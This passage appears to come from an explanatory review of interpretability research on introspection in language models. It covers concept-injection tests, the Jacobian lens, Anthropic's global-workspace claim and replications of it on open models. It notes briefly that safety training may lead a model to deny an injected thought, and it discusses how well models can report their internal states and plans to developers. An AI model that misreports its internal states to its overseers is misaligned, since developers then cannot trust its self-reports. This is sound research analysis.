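The result was very sensitive to the prompt. Giving Llama 70B a document with information about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while the smaller Qwen model did better with the document. A single detection rate is therefore not very informative about a model unless the prompt wording is fixed, and comparing rates between Claude and open models is even less informative. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that introspection and refusal mechanisms are also in tension in many current models, so a model might deny having an injected thought partly because of its safety training.

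### Noticing a disturbance and guessing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models can detect that something is wrong without knowing what it is, and then guess something familiar. Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, extensively repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models. The models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

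Timing supports this explanation. The models needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept, and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. If they had read the concept directly from their activations, one might expect them to detect the injection and name the concept at the same time.

This doesn't fully explain Lindsey's successes, because his judge required the right concept. A model that always guessed "apple" would be right about one concept in 50 at most. But a model could still pass his test without reading the concept if it detected a disturbance, said so, and then named the right concept because the steering was still pushing it towards that word. In that case, only the detection would be introspective. Correct names take longer to appear, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. *Latent Introspection* is more useful here because its researchers removed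 the steering before asking the question.

Lederman and Mahowald also considered whether the model might detect the injection by inference. Steering changes which text the model expects, so the actual text may look unusual, and the model could infer interference from this. Removing the steering before asking the question doesn't rule this out, because the stored activations still contain its effects. The researchers don't deny that models introspect, and they argue that a mechanism for detecting anomalies without knowing their content is consistent with leading theories of human introspection. Such a mechanism would be much less useful for safety, however, because a model that can report only that something is unusual can't report its plans to developers.

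### The Jacobian lens and the "global workspace"

In July 2026, Anthropic made a broader claim about what models can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude keeps a small set of concepts in a form that many parts of the network can use. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people are conscious of information when it becomes available throughout the brain.

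They find these concepts with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older tool, the logit lens, takes the activations in a middle layer and converts them into token scores as if they came from the last layer. The J-lens first multiplies them by a matrix J:

logit lens: scores = W_U · norm(x)

J-lens: scores = W_U · norm(Jx)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step and W_U is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores. J measures how a tiny change to x would affect the last layer's activations, at the current token and at later ones, averaged over many prompts. A high score for "France" therefore means the activations generally make the model more likely to say "France" at some point, even if it isn't about to. The token directions that the lens picks out make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

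Anthropic says that once "France" is in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the J-space direction for Spanish with the one for French. Claude then identified the passage as French but kept writing in Spanish. When they removed the strongest J-space content, Claude remained fluent but got worse at flexible reasoning.

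### Repeating the workspace experiments on Qwen

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them with the paper. The collection, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. The three, who had seen an advance draft, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, whereas Anthropic had used about 1,000 prompts.

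| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping concepts to change what the model reports | weak effect in the right direction |
| Telling the model to think about a concept | moderate success |
| Multilingual text and typing errors | replicated |
| Word associations | low scores, but relevant words ranked much higher than others |
| Facts that need two steps | swapping the intermediate step worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
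| Planning in poetry | failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | failed |

Nanda writes that they replicated the core claims of Anthropic's paper, and he finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. The table supports a more cautious reading, since two-step facts, poetry and arithmetic are among the experiments he found most persuasive, and none of them clearly replicated.

Two-step facts are the most informative of these. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne, and a researcher swaps "France" for another country in its activations. If the answer changes, the model may have been using France as an intermediate step. But the answer could also change because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. Anthropic checked for this and found that, in the relevant layers of Claude, swapping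 the intermediate step worked much better than swapping the answer. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well, so the second explanation remains possible. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. He also thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to Qwen's weaker abilities or to mistakes by his team.

*MicroLens* (2026) gives clearer support for J-lens swaps in open models. On two fact-lookup tasks, swapping one entity for another produced the new entity's answer for 73% and 45% of pairs. With logit-lens directions in the same layers, the figures were 2% and 16%, and a random change of the same size worked at most 1% of the time. The random control matters because a large enough disturbance can change almost any answer. But these swaps replace a word in the prompt, which is a less demanding test than replacing an unstated intermediate step.

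The swaps worked for only one of 100 antonym pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, the J-lens read the activations at the word "comfortable" as formatting tokens, and a swap to "unfold" left the answer as "uncomfortable". *MicroLens* therefore recommends checking whether the J-lens shows a word at its own position before trying to swap it. The logit lens was better for simply making a model say a chosen word. It succeeded for at least 90% of items from about layer 7, while the J-lens needed layer 22 or later.

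### What the averaging selects

Some of the J-space's properties may follow from how the lens works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the averaging favours directions along which a small push has a large effect on later activations, and a similar effect in different contexts and at different distances into the following text. If a direction has opposite effects in different contexts, those effects cancel out in the average, even if both are large.

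Because the method selects directions for large and consistent effects, it would be expected to find influential ones whether or not the model has a workspace. This weakens one of Gurnee and colleagues' arguments for a workspace, that J-space representations have an unusually large influence on the rest of the network. Their finding that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in any layer does not have this problem. The mathematical paper proves that a direction chosen in this way could explain arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variance, so the small share is a fact about Claude rather than a result of the selection method.

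The comparison with the brain is harder to test, and Nanda declined to judge it. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but say one important sign is not yet fully established. In people, information enters awareness abruptly once a stimulus is strong enough. To test for this in a model, they suggest showing it images with gradually increasing contrast and checking whether the J-space activates suddenly while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. After reading their first draft, Anthropic added an experiment with ambiguous evidence, in which early layers represented the ambiguity and later ones quickly settled on a single interpretation.
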